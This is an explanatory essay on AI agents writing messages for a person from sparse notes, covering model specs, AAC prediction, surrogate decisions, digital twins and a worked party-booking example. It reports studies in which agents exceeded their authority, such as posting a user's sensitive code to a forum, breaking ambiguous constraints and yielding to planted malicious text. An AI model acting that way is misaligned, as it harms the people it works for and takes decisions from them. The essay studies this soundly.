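OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to use judgment in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

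The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to its predecessor. The detailed wording of the *Model Spec* (2025) is therefore still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach. Four of the 2025 version's instructions apply directly to writing on someone's behalf.

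The 2025 text's guidance on the letter and spirit of instructions tells the model to consider a person's underlying intent, the context and their "plausible implicit goals" as well as their literal words. The model must not pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own.

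Second, the model must stay within an *agreed scope of autonomy*, which sets the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare this to a consultant's scope of work and require the user's "explicit or implicit agreement", which is close to what the Restatement calls actual authority. The model may not go beyond this scope even when that seems to be in the user's best interest.

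OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a semi-structured form, with fields for the permitted tools and any constraints on them, the latest time, and the maximum cost. These fields suit a hotel booking, but none covers what the model may promise Ruth or tell her about the principal. That would have to go in the free-text field for "additional details".

Third, the model should minimise *side effects*, especially irreversible ones. The listed examples include sending an email, buying tickets and deleting files. In the 2025 text this was a root-level rule, which no user could override. The 2026 revision moved it to the user level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz was sad to see the change, but also reported Claude Opus's view that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

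The 2025 text tells the model to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", partly to prevent trivial questions. Instructions override this default, even when they are only implied.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith explain that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, generally prefers cultivating judgment to relying on rules. They write that helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and go beyond "naive instruction-following", and that Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally.

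Claude's constitution calls the parties Claude works for its "principals". These are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users. Ruth isn't one of them, but Claude still owes her honesty and consideration, much as a decent negotiator doesn't lie to the other side while representing someone else. The constitution also lists not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf among the standards of a good professional.

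Claude's honesty rules mainly govern its own sincere assertions, so they fit awkwardly with letters written in someone else's name. A persuasive essay a user requests isn't a lie, because both sides understand that Claude isn't giving its own view. In the reply to Ruth, "I" refers to the principal, so "I have two reports due that month" isn't a claim about Claude either. But Ruth doesn't know that Claude wrote the reply. If Claude invented the reports, the principal hasn't lied, since they never saw the sentence, and Claude hasn't said anything false about itself. Ruth has still been misled, so the rule against deceiving third parties seems the right one to apply.

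### Where the instructions conflict

With detailed instructions, these principles mostly agree. With twelve words of notes they start to pull apart.

Filling gaps can conflict with controlling side effects. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company expects models working as agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. A model booking a trip can do these separately, by picking a hotel and then asking before it pays. But if a model sends a letter the person hasn't reviewed, any detail it invented takes effect immediately.

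The usual advice about ambiguity doesn't work well here either. The 2025 Spec tells the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. In a chat, the model can offer two versions and explain the difference. But Ruth should get one letter, without a note saying the model assumed the sender was sincerely interested in next year.

According to a more useful line in the 2025 text, a model that can't resolve an uncertainty should make reasonable assumptions that are acceptable "across plausible scenarios". The note "Maybe next yr" could be real interest or a polite no. "Perhaps we could talk about next year" is acceptable on both readings, but "I'd love to do it next year" is acceptable only if the interest is real.

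The model can fill only some gaps in the notes by assuming the principal wants what an average reasonable person would want. Almost nobody wants to insult Ruth by accident, so the model can safely assume that the principal doesn't. But an average person declining an invitation might also praise the event, apologise twice and suggest lunch. A principal who is known for being blunt, or who privately thinks the panel is a waste of time, wants none of that. What people usually prefer is weak evidence of what this person thinks about this panel.

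Another conflict is between what the principal wants and what they have decided. The AI may know that the principal has accepted every second-year invitation so far, and predict with some confidence that they will accept Ruth's. The 2026 Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns the model that predicting a person's choice is different from the person having made it. It also allows the model to point out that a user might regret an angry email, so that the user can reflect. If nobody will read the draft before it is sent, the model has no good moment to do this. It has to send the angry email unchanged, soften it or hold it back, and each option partly makes the decision for the user.

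Concern for the principal's best interests can also lead a model to disclose too much. Ruth would probably be more understanding if she knew about the principal's treatment, and the friendship might benefit. A model that cares about the principal's deep interests could mention the treatment for that reason. Under OpenAI's scope rule, the benefit doesn't justify a disclosure the principal never agreed to. The scope rule gives the better answer here because the principal can still tell Ruth later but can't undo a disclosure.

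The hardest conflict is between Ruth and the principal. Suppose the principal told the AI to give "too much on" as the reason, but the calendar for that month is nearly empty, which is some evidence that the reason is an excuse. Refusing to pass it on would be presumptuous, because people can have too much on without putting it in a calendar. But the AI shouldn't strengthen it to "I'm fully booked until June", which the calendar contradicts and the principal never said. Repeating the reason as vaguely as the principal gave it respects their choice without adding a lie.

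Askell and Carlsmith argue that clear rules make most sense when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, or when there is reason to think individual judgment isn't robust enough. Both conditions apply to promises and private facts in a message that the principal won't see, but they hardly apply to the choice between "Dear" and "Hi".

### How often agents exceed their authority

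In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to test this. They collected 44 real cases in which an AI agent had gone beyond what its user asked for, and turned each into an *authorization contract* containing the user's instruction, criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions the user had not authorized. For the reply to Ruth, the instruction would be the notes, the completion criterion would be that Ruth learns the answer is no, and the unauthorized actions might include promising to join next year and revealing the treatment.

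The researchers then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks. Each task runs in a simulated environment where the agent can finish properly, but the researchers deliberately didn't block the forbidden actions. The user is another AI model that follows a near-scripted policy. Much like a principal who is in a meeting, it doesn't monitor the agent and replies only when contacted.

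In one example, a user asks an agent for help with a programming error and allows it to read an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but in the process it posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account, though the user never gave it permission to post in their name.

The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one listed forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, to 26.6%, for the Chinese model GLM 5.3 at high effort. The rate was nearly the same among completed runs, at 19.1%, so finishing the job did not indicate that an agent had stayed within bounds.

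More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, though the direction of the effect varied between models. This is a little surprising, because one might expect a model that thinks longer to notice that nobody had asked for the extra step. Longer thinking may also produce more reasons to take that step, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

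In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under innocent pressure (23.5% of runs) than under pressure from malicious text planted in the environment (17.6%). The innocent pressures include vague instructions, phrases with two plausible readings, old instructions that no longer apply, and information from another session that looks relevant. An AI working from brief notes and a large record will meet all of these regularly. Agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that could be chance.

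Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, agent software, reasoning effort and type of task, but it is still only a correlation. An agent that notices a boundary may be more likely to ask about it and to respect it, in which case making a careless agent ask more questions might help much less. The simulated user also always answered, however often it was asked. The researchers say studies with real people are needed before treating asking as the cause.

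Everyday rates of overstepping could be a good deal lower than the 19.2% Zhang and colleagues report, because every task in their test contains a pressure to overstep and 118 of the 286 contain an attack. The figure is therefore weak support for their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. But the test counts only the actions on each task's list, so an agent that avoids those and adds an unwanted opinion or an extra personal detail still passes. Such additions are the main worry when an AI writes for someone.

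An AI judge scored every run, and to check its scoring, the researchers had a human review 100 runs without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on authorization in 97 of them. In one of the disagreements, the user had asked the agent to send a booking agent the performance dates from their show records. The agent's list of forbidden actions included sending the full export, which contained guest lists, ticket barcodes and venue access codes. The agent sent the dates with the venue, city and ticket tier for each show, plus a short memo. The human thought the extra details went beyond permission to send dates, while the AI judge treated them as helpful context.

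Implied authority gives a partial answer. A date is of little use to a booking agent without a city, and probably a venue, so the request arguably implies permission to include them. The ticket tier is harder to defend, since it hints at what the performer earns and the agent may be about to negotiate a fee. Whether including the memo was justified depends on what was in it. A performer who wanted to keep the venues private could reasonably disagree with all of this, but could have prevented the problem by writing "dates only".

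## Filling gaps by predicting what the principal would say

An AI with permission to fill a gap in someone's notes still has to predict what that person would say. Researchers have studied versions of this problem for decades, mostly in higher-stakes cases. Their results suggest that machines predict fairly well when a person has already chosen their words and only needs help communicating them. Machines and close relatives both do worse when they also have to predict what the person would decide.

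### Devices that turn a few letters into speech

People who can't speak, or can't always speak, use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which ranges from letter boards to tablets that read typed text aloud. Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, put the average typing speed of non-speaking users at close to five words a minute, a small fraction of the speed of ordinary speech.

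In *abbreviation expansion*, the user types only the first letter of each word. *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a version developed at Google. A user who hears "Would you like to sit down?" might type "n,imfsu" to get "No, I'm fine standing up". A language model generates 128 candidate replies from the question and the abbreviation. The software discards any whose initials don't match and shows the user the five most frequent of the rest. Contractions count as two letters, so "can't" never comes out as "can".

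For replies to the opening line of a conversation, the system found the right phrase more than 70% of the time when the abbreviation had ten characters or fewer. It saved up to 77% of keystrokes on those phrases. Giving the model one previous line of the conversation more than doubled its accuracy.

*Keyword expansion* leaves more to the model. *KWickChat* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) generates whole sentences from a few keywords, using some details about the user and what the other person has said. From "panel" and "busy", a system like this could produce "I'm too busy for the panel" or "Will the panel be busy?"

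According to Cai and colleagues, KWickChat saved 77% of keystrokes at a word error rate threshold of 0.65. The *word error rate* is the number of words someone would have to change, add or delete to reach the intended sentence, divided by the number of words in that sentence. A threshold of 0.65 is very loose. If a user means "I can't do the panel" and gets "I can do the panel", the meaning is reversed, but only one word in five is wrong, so the rate is 0.2. The measure is useful for comparing keyboards but is a poor guide to faithfulness.

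Google's later system, SpeakFaster, combines initials with keywords. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, give the example of someone who types "ishpitb" to say "I saw him play in the bedroom". If the closest option the system offers is "I saw him play in the backyard", the user can ask for other words beginning with b or spell out "bedr". In the worst case they spell out every word, so they can still say what they mean, though the system may slow them down.

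In simulations, SpeakFaster saved about 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% for a conventional predictive keyboard. Two men with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, also tested it, typing with their eyes. One man's speed rose from 4.1 to 6.5 words a minute on scripted dialogues. The other, who averaged 8.1 words a minute in daily life, reached 10.4 in test conversations.

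The system was less helpful when people made up their own sentences. For the first man, initials alone were enough in 78% of scripted turns and 67% of unscripted ones. When he asked for a replacement word, the right one appeared 58% of the time in scripted dialogues and only 21% of the time in unscripted ones. Those are small samples from one person, but 19 volunteers typing on phones showed a similar pattern. Compared with using an ordinary keyboard, they were on average 13% faster on scripted lines and 10% slower on their own replies. Part of the delay came from reading the options, since choosing a phrase took three to six times as long as typing a letter.

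An AI that sends messages without review avoids this delay, but its first guess has to be right. Google counted a prediction as accurate if the right phrase appeared anywhere in the list of five. A system that always sent its top guess would be right less often, and no one could reject a wrong guess like "backyard" before it was sent.

### Speed, control and sounding like yourself

AAC users want to communicate faster, but they also want the words to be what they would say. In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 AAC users tried a language model's suggestions for extending short replies, answering biographical questions and asking for help. They thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but they wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences. *Bridging the Social & Technical Divide in Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Martin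 and Nagalakshmi, 2024) similarly describes AAC users as enthusiastic but cautious, because a model can write fluently without writing exactly what the person wants.

For some users, sounding like themselves includes their accent. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites research in which AAC users often prioritised vocal quality and regional accents, and suggests asking users to rate whether a generated voice feels like an extension of themselves. Humour is harder for a predictor, because a good joke is often a sentence it would rank as unlikely. *Why So Serious?* (2024), which is about joking through AAC devices, warns that relying heavily on auto-complete may limit people's ability to make spontaneous, less predictable comments.

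The most thorough test of a personal model had one participant, Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who has used AAC full-time for over a decade. He recorded everything he typed in face-to-face conversation for seven months, a total of 19,764 messages. In Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' *I, Robot?* (2025), the team trained a language model on those messages, and he then used the model every day for three months. He accepted a suggestion in 153 of 6,564 messages (2.3%), most often taking a single word.

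The figure is low partly because the app made a suggestion after nearly every word, and the model received only the unfinished message, not what the other person had said. The model did well on familiar topics. Its suggestions described his research in the mixture of Spanish and English he would have used himself, and at one meeting it contributed 74 words. When he helped a friend debug code, its suggestions were wrong or irrelevant in 66 of 68 messages. In more than two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

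Even the suggestions Weinberg accepted weren't all correct predictions. When he was describing someone's research, the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", and he kept the phrase because it was accurate, although he hadn't planned to say it. He also noticed that over time the model pulled conversations toward familiar patterns and vocabulary. So when a principal accepts a sentence, that is good evidence that they are willing to say it, but weaker evidence that they would have said it without the suggestion.

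His record was also less complete than its size suggests. Because he knew the app was saving his words, he swore less and made fewer dark jokes, and he once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team then filtered out messages he didn't want to disclose and profanity he didn't trust the model to use appropriately. These choices were reasonable, but they produced a better-behaved version of him. An AI that consults a principal's sent email has a similar problem, because many people are more careful in writing than with friends.

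Bradford Smith, who has ALS and can't speak, gave a chatbot more freedom. He was the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. He uses the implant to control a cursor and has used Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to draft replies on X. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that one post to a user described Smith as "typing this straight from my brain". Smith later said he had asked Grok to turn existing text into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he told MIT Technology Review.

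On another occasion, a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, and Smith picked an AI suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. He was open about this and pleased with the joke. He saw the suggestion and chose it, so it didn't need to be a prediction of what he would have said, and it wasn't one. The claim about typing straight from his brain is more troublesome. The implant did let him type that way, but readers would naturally have taken the claim to mean that he had composed the post. Tangermann also raises the possibility that Musk, who controlled the implant company, the chatbot and the platform, could influence the answers, but the article contains no evidence that he did.

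Some implants need much less guesswork. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes an implant that decodes the words a man with ALS is trying to say, so he supplies every word himself. Over nearly two years he produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and he rated 92% of them as at least mostly correct. Neuralink's demonstrations have moved towards leaving more to the AI. Gubailovsky (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink shows control of the AI agent Grok by thought*, reports that a trial participant mentally summoned a Grok agent and gave it a task.

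Nearly everyone in these AAC studies chose or confirmed the words before anyone else heard them, so the studies are poor evidence about messages sent without review. Review also depends on the user being able to check the text. AssistiveWare's *Let's look before we leap* points out that a literate user can judge generated text, but that relying on a model can bypass the language skills needed to judge it. In facilitated communication, helpers unwittingly wrote the messages themselves, which is a reason to take that warning seriously.

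### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient can't make a medical decision and has left no instructions, doctors in the United States usually ask a relative for a *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, even if the relative would choose differently for themselves. If nobody knows the patient well enough to do this, the usual fallback is whatever seems to be in the patient's best interests. An English court applied the same idea in *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), when it approved payments to relatives from the estate of a man who had lost mental capacity, reasoning that he would have wanted to support them.

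*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, reviews how well *surrogates*, the people who would decide for a patient, predict which treatments the patient would want. It combines 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The studies asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a severe stroke, and separately asked surrogates to predict the patients' answers. The surrogates' predictions matched the patients' answers 68% of the time.

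That is only a little better than a coin toss, even though many of the surrogates were spouses or children. That accuracy may not even require knowing the patient. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always answers "refuse" is right 70% of the time. William Smucker and colleagues tested this idea in 2000 and found that the most common preference predicted older patients' choices about as well as their chosen surrogates did.

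In the 2006 review, surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed their wishes with them. Peter Ditto and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2001 with 401 older outpatients and their surrogates, some of whom reviewed the patient's written directive or discussed it together. None of the interventions improved the surrogates' predictions. The conversations may have been too general to settle the particular cases the researchers asked about. Similarly, a principal who tells an assistant "I hate panels" has not said what to tell a friend who is organising one.

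Some of the errors lean toward the predictor's own preferences. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own treatment wishes than to those of the person they were predicting for. A language model has no treatment wishes to project, but its default phrasing and opinions can skew a letter in much the same way. If most of the refusals it learned from express regret, a refusal it writes will probably make the principal sound regretful too.

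### Replacing the relative with a predictor

If relatives are only about as accurate as someone who always guesses the most common answer, a statistical model might predict better. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar people, using details such as age, sex and religion. They meant it mainly to help relatives, who often find these decisions distressing.

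Brian Earp and colleagues went further in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed training a language model on what the patient had written and decided, including emails, social media posts and medical records. This resembles an AI that uses a principal's record to write for them, except that the output is a treatment preference.

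The best-known objection is that group statistics are the wrong kind of evidence for a judgment about one person. Suppose a thousand people watch a rodeo and only a hundred paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, there is a 90% chance that this person sneaked in, but most people think a court shouldn't find against them on that figure alone. Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that predicting a patient's wishes from population data has a similar problem, because it relies on what people like the patient tend to want and uses no evidence from the patient.

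Training a model on the patient's own words answers much of this objection, but not all of it. The model can still fill gaps in the patient's record with patterns learned from other people, and its output doesn't show which source it used. For example, a prediction that she would refuse a ventilator might be based on an email about her father's death or on how women her age usually answer.

Another objection is that patients care about more than accuracy. A 2012 review by Brenna Kelly, Rid and Wendler found that people also wanted to involve their family in the decision and to spare them a burden. Someone might reasonably prefer to have their wife decide, knowing she could get it wrong. Her decision would then follow the patient's wishes about who should decide, even if she chose a treatment the patient wouldn't have wanted.

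Courts have sometimes required more than a confident prediction of what someone would want. Nancy Cruzan's parents wanted to stop the tube feeding that kept her alive after a car crash left her permanently unconscious. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court let Missouri require clear and convincing evidence of what Cruzan had wanted, rather than accept her parents' belief about what she would choose.

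The hospital comparison is limited because someone has to decide about a ventilator. Doing nothing is also a decision and may be fatal. But the reply to Ruth can go out without any opinion on the panel's quality. A relative with a 68% chance of being right may be a patient's best option, while an AI with the same odds can usually leave out the sentence it would have to guess.

### Language-model copies of individuals

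A *digital twin* here is a language model given detailed information about one person and told to respond as that person. Some people would like to send one to work in their place. *I did not know people talk without thinking about it* (Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) quotes Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, on sending a digital version of himself to a call "so I can go to the beach".

Joon Sung Park and colleagues published the best-known test, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, in 2024. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and asked it to answer questions from a long-running social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later and matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. Dividing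 the first figure by the second gives the headline result of 85%. When the model received only demographic details, it scored about 71% on the same adjusted scale, so the interviews helped considerably.

The adjustment is a fair way to judge the model, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that the person would change within two weeks. It is less reassuring for the principal, since a letter that gives last month's opinion still misrepresents someone who has since changed their mind. The raw 69% is close to the 68% for medical surrogates, but this is mostly a coincidence, because the questions and the number of possible answers were different.

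Olivier Toubia and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. Their AI twins of these people matched about 72% of the held-back answers, while the people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, a larger test the same year, was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues compared people with their twins in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged about 0.2, so the twins explained only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data made the twins better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but did little to improve their predictions of exact answers. The twins were more accurate for people with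 more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so someone with unusual views would probably get a less accurate twin.

A twin can match 70% of answers and still barely distinguish one person from another, because people often give the same answers. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support a new bus lane, 40 oppose it, and a model has no other information about them. If it predicts "support" for everyone, it is right about 60 residents but wrongly shows unanimous support. If it labels 60 residents as supporters and 40 as opponents at random, it gets the split right but is right about only 52 residents on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). With this little information, the most accurate way to predict individual answers is to assign the majority's opinion to everyone, including the 40 opponents.

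This is why we can learn little about Ruth's correspondent from impressive results about groups. Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects in 70 survey experiments in the United States. Those effects are averages over many people, so errors about individuals can cancel out, which can't happen in a letter written for one person.

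Telling a model which groups a person belongs to can make it worse at predicting what they would say. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson asked models to answer as people with particular demographic identities. The answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine such people think than to what group members said, and they were less varied. An AI that knows its principal is a retired nurse may therefore write a generic retired nurse's letter. It can be hard to object to any single sentence, because each is plausible, even when the letter isn't what this nurse would have written.

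Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. But they still can't observe a view that the principal hasn't formed yet, which matters most in conversation. Beneteau and colleagues interviewed nine AAC users who prepare statements for meetings in advance, much as someone would have to prepare a twin. They study agendas, go over previous meetings and rehearse how the device pronounces each phrase. This is difficult even for people with years of practice. One asked, "How would I know what [other people in the meeting will] be telling me?" Another described predicting how people he knows will react and writing out his lines, while being ready to "pivot if something changes", which a twin would have to do without him.

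### Predicting a view and having permission to state it

Even an accurate prediction of what the principal thinks doesn't establish that the AI may say it. Suppose the principal has complained about the panel to her sister in a dozen emails, and the AI correctly concludes that she thinks it is a waste of time. She still wouldn't want the AI to tell Ruth that. People keep many opinions from particular audiences, and a system that predicts only what she thinks won't detect which ones she would withhold.

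It is better to predict what she would *say to Ruth*, and an AI with enough of her past letters might do that well. But, as OpenAI recognises in its guidance, even a correct prediction of what she would say isn't a decision she has made. If the AI accepts next year's panel because it predicts she would, she loses the months in which she might have changed her mind.

Weinberg and colleagues describe a model that added correct personal information where it didn't belong. It sometimes brought up Weinberg's religious background when he was introducing himself to an academic or chatting to a colleague about the weekend. Once, he typed a couple of words about his family history and the model completed the story accurately, using details he had mentioned only once or twice in seven months. He found this impressive but invasive. Training for better accuracy would probably make this more common, because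 the model was already right about him.

Weinberg could ignore those suggestions, but people reading his screen sometimes saw them first and thought he had written them. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." If the same model had written and sent his email, the message would have included the religious details.

The principal's notes also contain some evidence about what the AI has permission to add. She left out the greeting because any assistant would know to add one, but she probably left out the medical treatment on purpose. An omission is therefore only weak evidence that she doesn't want something said if it is a routine courtesy, but much stronger evidence if it is personal and she could easily have mentioned it. An AI that only predicts likely content would treat both omissions as gaps to fill.

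A person's permission can justify more uses of prediction. While she is well, a patient could ask her doctors to follow a preference predictor, and the treatment decision would then rest partly on her own choice. A principal could similarly tell an assistant to decline all panels this year and give whatever reason she usually gives. The assistant could then reasonably search her past refusals, find that she nearly always says her diary is full, and tell Ruth that, unless this year's diary plainly contradicts it.

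The same goes for choices that the AI has to make anyway. If the principal has written to Ruth in French forty times with *tu*, the AI can tell from that record to use *tu* rather than *vous*. Forty emails to her sister about how dull the panel is would show her opinion of it just as clearly, but the AI should still keep that opinion out of the letter.

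## Deciding line by line what to add, leave out or hold back

An AI may know roughly what its principal has permitted and what she would say, but it still has to choose the actual sentences. An invented case shows one way to do this.

Ana has reserved a hall for a party on the 14th. Marco, the owner, has asked whether she is still coming and wants an answer by tomorrow. Ana is about to spend three days with no phone signal, so she leaves her AI these notes for a reply:

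> can't do the 14th. still want the hall. max 4k. sorry about last time.

The AI can also consult her record. Her calendar shows a hospital visit on the 14th and a free day on the 21st, and her sent folder contains a few old emails to Marco. The AI could work through the reply like this:

1. Ask Ana the most consequential questions before she leaves.
2. Separate what she wants Marco to read from what she is telling the AI.
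3. List what the message must say.
4. List possible additions by kind.
5. Remove any that Ana hasn't authorised, however likely they are to be true.
6. Weigh the rest.
7. Write the message.
8. Keep a log of the basis for each sentence.

### Asking before she leaves

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells a model to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and before booking anything, the model replies with a short list of its planned bookings, including a total budget of $4,000. Ana could check a list like that in under a minute.

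Answers help more when they come early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from tasks for AI agents, then supplied it at different points while the agents worked. On one set of tasks, agents that were never told the goal had a 0.40 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Learning the goal a tenth of the way through raised that to 0.78, almost as good as the 0.80 they got with full instructions. Learning it 70% of the way through didn't help. The samples were small, so these figures are rough. Mistakes in a letter are harder to correct than mistakes in most of these tasks, because Marco can act on the letter as soon as it arrives.

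Models often don't ask the user questions without being prompted. Gulati and colleagues ran 100 sessions with each of three models that could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. All three have successors, which may behave differently.

Models can also notice a gap and still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Most models identified roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked outright whether each was ambiguous, but when simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask less. Ana's calendar could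 have a similar effect, because a free day on the 21st makes it look as if the missing date has been found.

Developers can train models to ask better clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone wasn't enough, since models either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question when the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, frozen model assigns to the correct answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly scores a question by how far the reply shifts the model's estimates toward the user's real goal. By either standard, asking Ana for a new date would be worthwhile.

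An agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague or clear. This is much better than hardly ever asking, but the agent still gets about one decision in six wrong.

A useful question must also be one Ana can answer. She can explain her budget, but she doesn't know which days Marco has free. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model for programming tasks that picks questions by their relevance and by whether the user is likely to know the answer. The model matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, deducts four points out of ten when a model's questions miss the most critical unknown.

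The wording of the AI's questions matters too. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing information and found that the most common fault in their questions was packing several into one. If the AI texts Ana "Is the 4k for Marco, is the 21st OK, and should I say why?", she may well reply "yes", and the AI will have learned very little.

The AI should ask Ana "Can I suggest another date, and which?" and, separately, "Should I tell Marco about the 4k?" If she has time for only one question, it should probably be the one about the date, because her answer could save several emails, while the AI can fairly safely leave the limit out by default. Asking may also help the AI stay within its authority. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents that consulted the user first overstepped less often, although that is only a correlation.

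Suppose, though, that Ana has already gone.

### Who "max 4k" is for

Three of Ana's four notes are plainly meant for Marco to hear. The fourth, "max 4k", could also be meant for him, as in "I can pay €4,000 at most", or it could be a private limit on what the AI may agree to.

If the limit was private and the AI reveals it, Marco might ask for €4,000 when he would have been happy with €3,000, costing Ana €1,000. If Ana wanted him to know and the AI leaves it out, he may quote €5,000, and they will need another email or two to sort it out. The second mistake does less harm, so the AI should leave the limit out of the letter. Either way, it must not agree to pay more than €4,000.

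AI agents often break constraints that their instructions leave unclear or omit, even when they finish the task. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made versions of 48 tasks in which the goal, the background information or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four kinds of agent software, for 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. When the constraints were ambiguous, agents finished in 72.3% of runs but kept to the constraints in only 46.6%. When the constraints were missing, they finished in 77.5% of runs but kept to the constraints in only 4.7%.

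The 4.7% figure is partly unfair to the agents, because the researchers scored them against rules that nobody had told them. The figure for ambiguous constraints is closer to Ana's situation, since she wrote down a limit and left only its purpose unclear. Agents also rarely asked about unclear constraints. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would have raised compliance by less than five percentage points in either condition.

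Ana shouldn't have to remember all this while packing. A product could give her a separate box for private instructions, or the AI could treat every spending limit as private unless she says otherwise.

### What must go in, and what might

Marco needs to learn that Ana can't do the 14th, that she still wants the hall, and that she is sorry about last time. A letter that leaves out any of these fails, even if it is well written.

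The AI could also add:

- wording, such as a greeting, a sign-off or "unfortunately"
- facts, such as that she has postponed the party, or what happened last time
- stances and feelings, such as that she loves the hall or feels terrible about last time
- commitments, such as that she will take the 21st, or that last time won't happen again
- disclosures, such as the hospital visit or the €4,000 limit.

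The AI should first remove what Ana hasn't authorised. It should cut the hospital visit because she gave no reason for missing the 14th and the job doesn't require one. Nor should it invent a family commitment instead. It should also drop the promise that last time won't happen again, because saying sorry doesn't imply a guarantee.

It is harder to decide whether the AI should propose the 21st. "Still want the hall" implies that Ana wants it on some other day, so the AI can arguably discuss dates, but it isn't clear that the AI can choose one. The AI can at least consider suggesting the 21st tentatively, which is easier to defend than booking the hall for that day.

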